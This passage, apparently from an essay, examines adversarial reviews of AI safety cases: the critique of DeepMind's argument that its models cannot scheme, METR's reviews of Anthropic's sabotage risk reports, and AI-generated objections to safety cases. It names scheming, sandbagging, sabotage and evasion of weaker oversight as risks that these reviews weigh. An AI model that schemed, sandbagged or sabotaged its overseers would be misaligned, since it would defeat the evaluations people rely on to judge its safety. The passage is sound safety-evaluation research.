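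"Internal deployment" is also ambiguous. An error would have limited consequences if the term means use by a few research teams, but could affect far more people if the term means use across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. Nobody can judge how strong the evidence needs to be until DeepMind says which it meant.

The third counter-case may rebut a claim DeepMind never made. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they chose to judge it as a deployment decision. The missing organisational evidence is a serious gap by that standard, but it would be odd to expect such evidence in an exploratory research paper.

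A few objections would apply to almost any AI model. For example, the reviewers argue that safety-critical industries often require failure rates of around one in a billion, and that nobody can demonstrate this by testing a system whose workings they don't understand. They are probably right, since by a standard rule of thumb it would take about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate that low. But a reviewer could have made this objection without reading DeepMind's paper, and it would apply equally to a much better argument. The reviewers write that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

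The reviewers' overall verdict, that the argument is not good enough to justify deployment, is therefore weak evidence about Gemini. A team applying aviation standards would have reached the same verdict on every AI model of the time. The finding that nine tests were nearly the same is much more informative, because the tests could have differed.

Some objections may also be false alarms caused by the reviewers' limited access to information. They found no list of hazards and no clear description of the system, but they acknowledge that DeepMind may have had such documents and not published them. If so, those objections are correct only about the published paper.

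### Half of the defeaters were already in the paper

The reviewers' appendix lists 20 defeaters and marks 10 as already noted by DeepMind. These 10 include some of the most important, such as sandbagging and the possibility that AI would face weaker oversight than people do. DeepMind was evidently able to see many of the weaknesses in its safety argument without an adversary.

However, DeepMind had not resolved these defeaters. According to the reviewers, it acknowledged that they were important and still expected the argument to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why those risks were acceptable. An outside critic may therefore help by insisting on answers as well as by finding flaws.

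The defeaters DeepMind missed were also of a different kind. Its own ten concern the quality of the tests and the comparison between AI and human employees. Six of the reviewers' ten additions question the reason for measuring those things at all, because they concern the wording of the top-level claim or whether a model needs both abilities. With only one review, the difference may be a coincidence, but it is also a plausible result of DeepMind's staff having spent months designing the tests.

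The review took about 78 working days, or nearly eight for each of the ten new defeaters. That overstates the time needed to find them, since the team was also learning the method and writing recommendations for future reviewers. The review would still be worth the time if one of the ten defeaters prevented a serious accident, but a developer that releases models every few months might not wait for it.

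### Did trying to refute the argument help?

The reviewers say that trying to show a system is unsafe is a powerful way to counter confirmation bias. Their project can't test this, because no other team reviewed the same argument without that aim. The reviewers were also outsiders, had relevant expertise, and followed a detailed method that required them to examine every step. Any of these could have produced the same objections.

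The reviewers' account of their first reading suggests that the later stages added less than one might expect. Each member read the safety case alone and wrote down initial doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the problems that the structured review later developed, and members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of them. The team had just studied the method and knew it was looking for doubts, so the first reading was not neutral. Still, it suggests that many of the review's findings came from expertise and independent reading.

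A few significant doubts from that first reading were missing from the later analysis. One was that the argument treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although a model might be able to scheme partially. Another was that DeepMind called this an inability argument but relied on human oversight, which would make it partly an argument about control.

No independent party judged whether the 20 defeaters were correct, so the review's precision is unknown. DeepMind was able to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no response from the company. The team also assessed the value of its own work. Its leader, Stephen Barrett, had already recommended this kind of adversarial review, so he had some reason to hope this one would go well.

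One objection has affected later work. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and they used DeepMind's argument as a starting point for the company's safety case. While developing the case, they withdrew DeepMind's justification for relying on oversight. This suggests the objection was substantive, though Barrett and Bloomfield had both worked on the original review and so were unlikely to ignore it.

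The same project also applied its method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. Testing arguments for danger as well as safety is a sensible precaution, because a method that found fatal gaps only in safety arguments would look more like a way to reach a preferred conclusion.

Appointing a critic who sincerely believes that AI is dangerous would not solve this problem. People often take sincere dissenters more seriously than appointed ones, but a critic who thinks all advanced AI is unsafe will reject nearly every safety case, just as a critic told to attack would. A critic convinced that the risks are exaggerated might approve nearly every one.

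### Reviewers with access to the developer

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI, has worked much more closely with a developer than DeepMind's reviewers, who had to rely on published papers and construct their own description of the system. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR drafts of its risk report, including an unredacted one, and other materials.

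This access helps reviewers tell an absent safeguard from an unpublished one, and it lets them comment while the developer can still change the document. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the second version. We can't tell from the two versions alone whether METR's comments caused the changes, but a reviewer who first sees a finished publication has much less chance of changing it.

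METR also reported strengths in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places. The summaries describe an external assessment, not an attempt to show that the models were unsafe. METR's role is therefore closer to that of a critic who reports what seems true than to that of an advocate assigned a side.

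METR still challenged the substance of an argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns a different Anthropic report, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR questioned survey evidence because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

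The last objection closely resembles the best objections to DeepMind's argument. Each developer had argued that its model fell short of a demanding threshold, full automation in one case and the stealth of the most skilled humans in the other. Both sets of reviewers replied that a model might cause serious harm before reaching the threshold. METR found this kind of flaw without trying to refute the whole report, so reviewers don't seem to need an adversarial aim to find it. But the two reviews covered different arguments, so they can't show which approach finds more flaws.

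Close access has its own drawbacks. Reviewers usually have to take some of the developer's answers on trust, and the developer decides what to share. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may also soften their criticism. The team that reviewed DeepMind's argument risked less by criticizing it but had less material to check.

### Objections written by AI

AI models could make adversarial review much faster, since they can produce objections, or "defeaters", in seconds. In a 2024 study, Viger and colleagues used AI to generate 171 defeaters for two large industrial safety cases. One, with 317 elements, was for a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The other, with 506 elements, was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN.

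Two safety experts rated each defeater on whether it stated what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay, and why it mattered. Each part scored 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater was that the collider relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous losses of the particle beam. It scored 2 for what and where but 1 for why, because the explanation was just an assumption that the monitor might fail. A vague complaint that the cruise control's radar was a "black box" scored 0 for where.

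*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed these ratings. In each safety case, each expert gave the top score to between 67% and 73% of the defeaters' explanations of why a problem mattered. But the experts often disagreed about which explanations deserved it. On the cruise control case, they gave the same score to 42 of 75 explanations, or 56%. If each had assigned the same mix of scores at random, they would have agreed on about 57%.

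The two experts agreed more often about where a problem lay, but that agreement was still only moderate. Their lists of good defeaters would therefore have been quite different. A developer that asked one expert to pick the AI's best objections would be relying heavily on that person's taste.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the rating instead, using defeaters on which the experts had agreed. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.84. The program can apply the experts' standards more consistently than the experts did, but it learned from the easier cases, and its ratings could be consistent and still be wrong.

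More importantly, neither the experts nor the program determined whether the flaws were real. Critic C's false claim that the testers had miscounted the water company score could earn full marks, because it is specific about the error, its location and why it would matter. The ratings are a useful measure of whether an objection is clear enough to investigate, but they don't measure precision or recall.

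When AI reviews a whole safety case, the results are similarly mixed. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) gave four models explicit review criteria and several safety and assurance cases to assess. The best were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, both well behind today's models. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too generic to help the people who wrote the cases. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

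Human reviewers can be superficial too. Yu and colleagues mention a safety case for air traffic control that runs to more than 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may end up commenting on its presentation. AI might be most useful for finding every place where the argument relies on a particular test or assumption, leaving an expert to decide whether that test or assumption is sound.

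If AI produces hundreds of objections, somebody also has to keep track of them. *Defeater Cards* reviews 46 papers and draws up 16 criteria for recording an objection. Besides a reason and a severity rating, each record should include who or what raised the objection, how they found it, which part of the system it affects and under what conditions. It should also include the replies from the safety argument's authors, and objections they rejected should be kept. Requiring reasons should discourage frivolous challenges, though a critic trained to win can learn to give reasons for a quibble. The paper tries the cards on two systems but does not yet test whether they help reviewers.

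Such records could supply the comparison that the review of DeepMind's argument lacked. A company could note whether each objection came from someone assigned to attack the argument, someone who really doubted it, or an AI model, and later, whether engineers found the objection correct. After enough reviews, it could calculate each source's precision. It would learn less about recall, since nobody would record a flaw that everyone missed.
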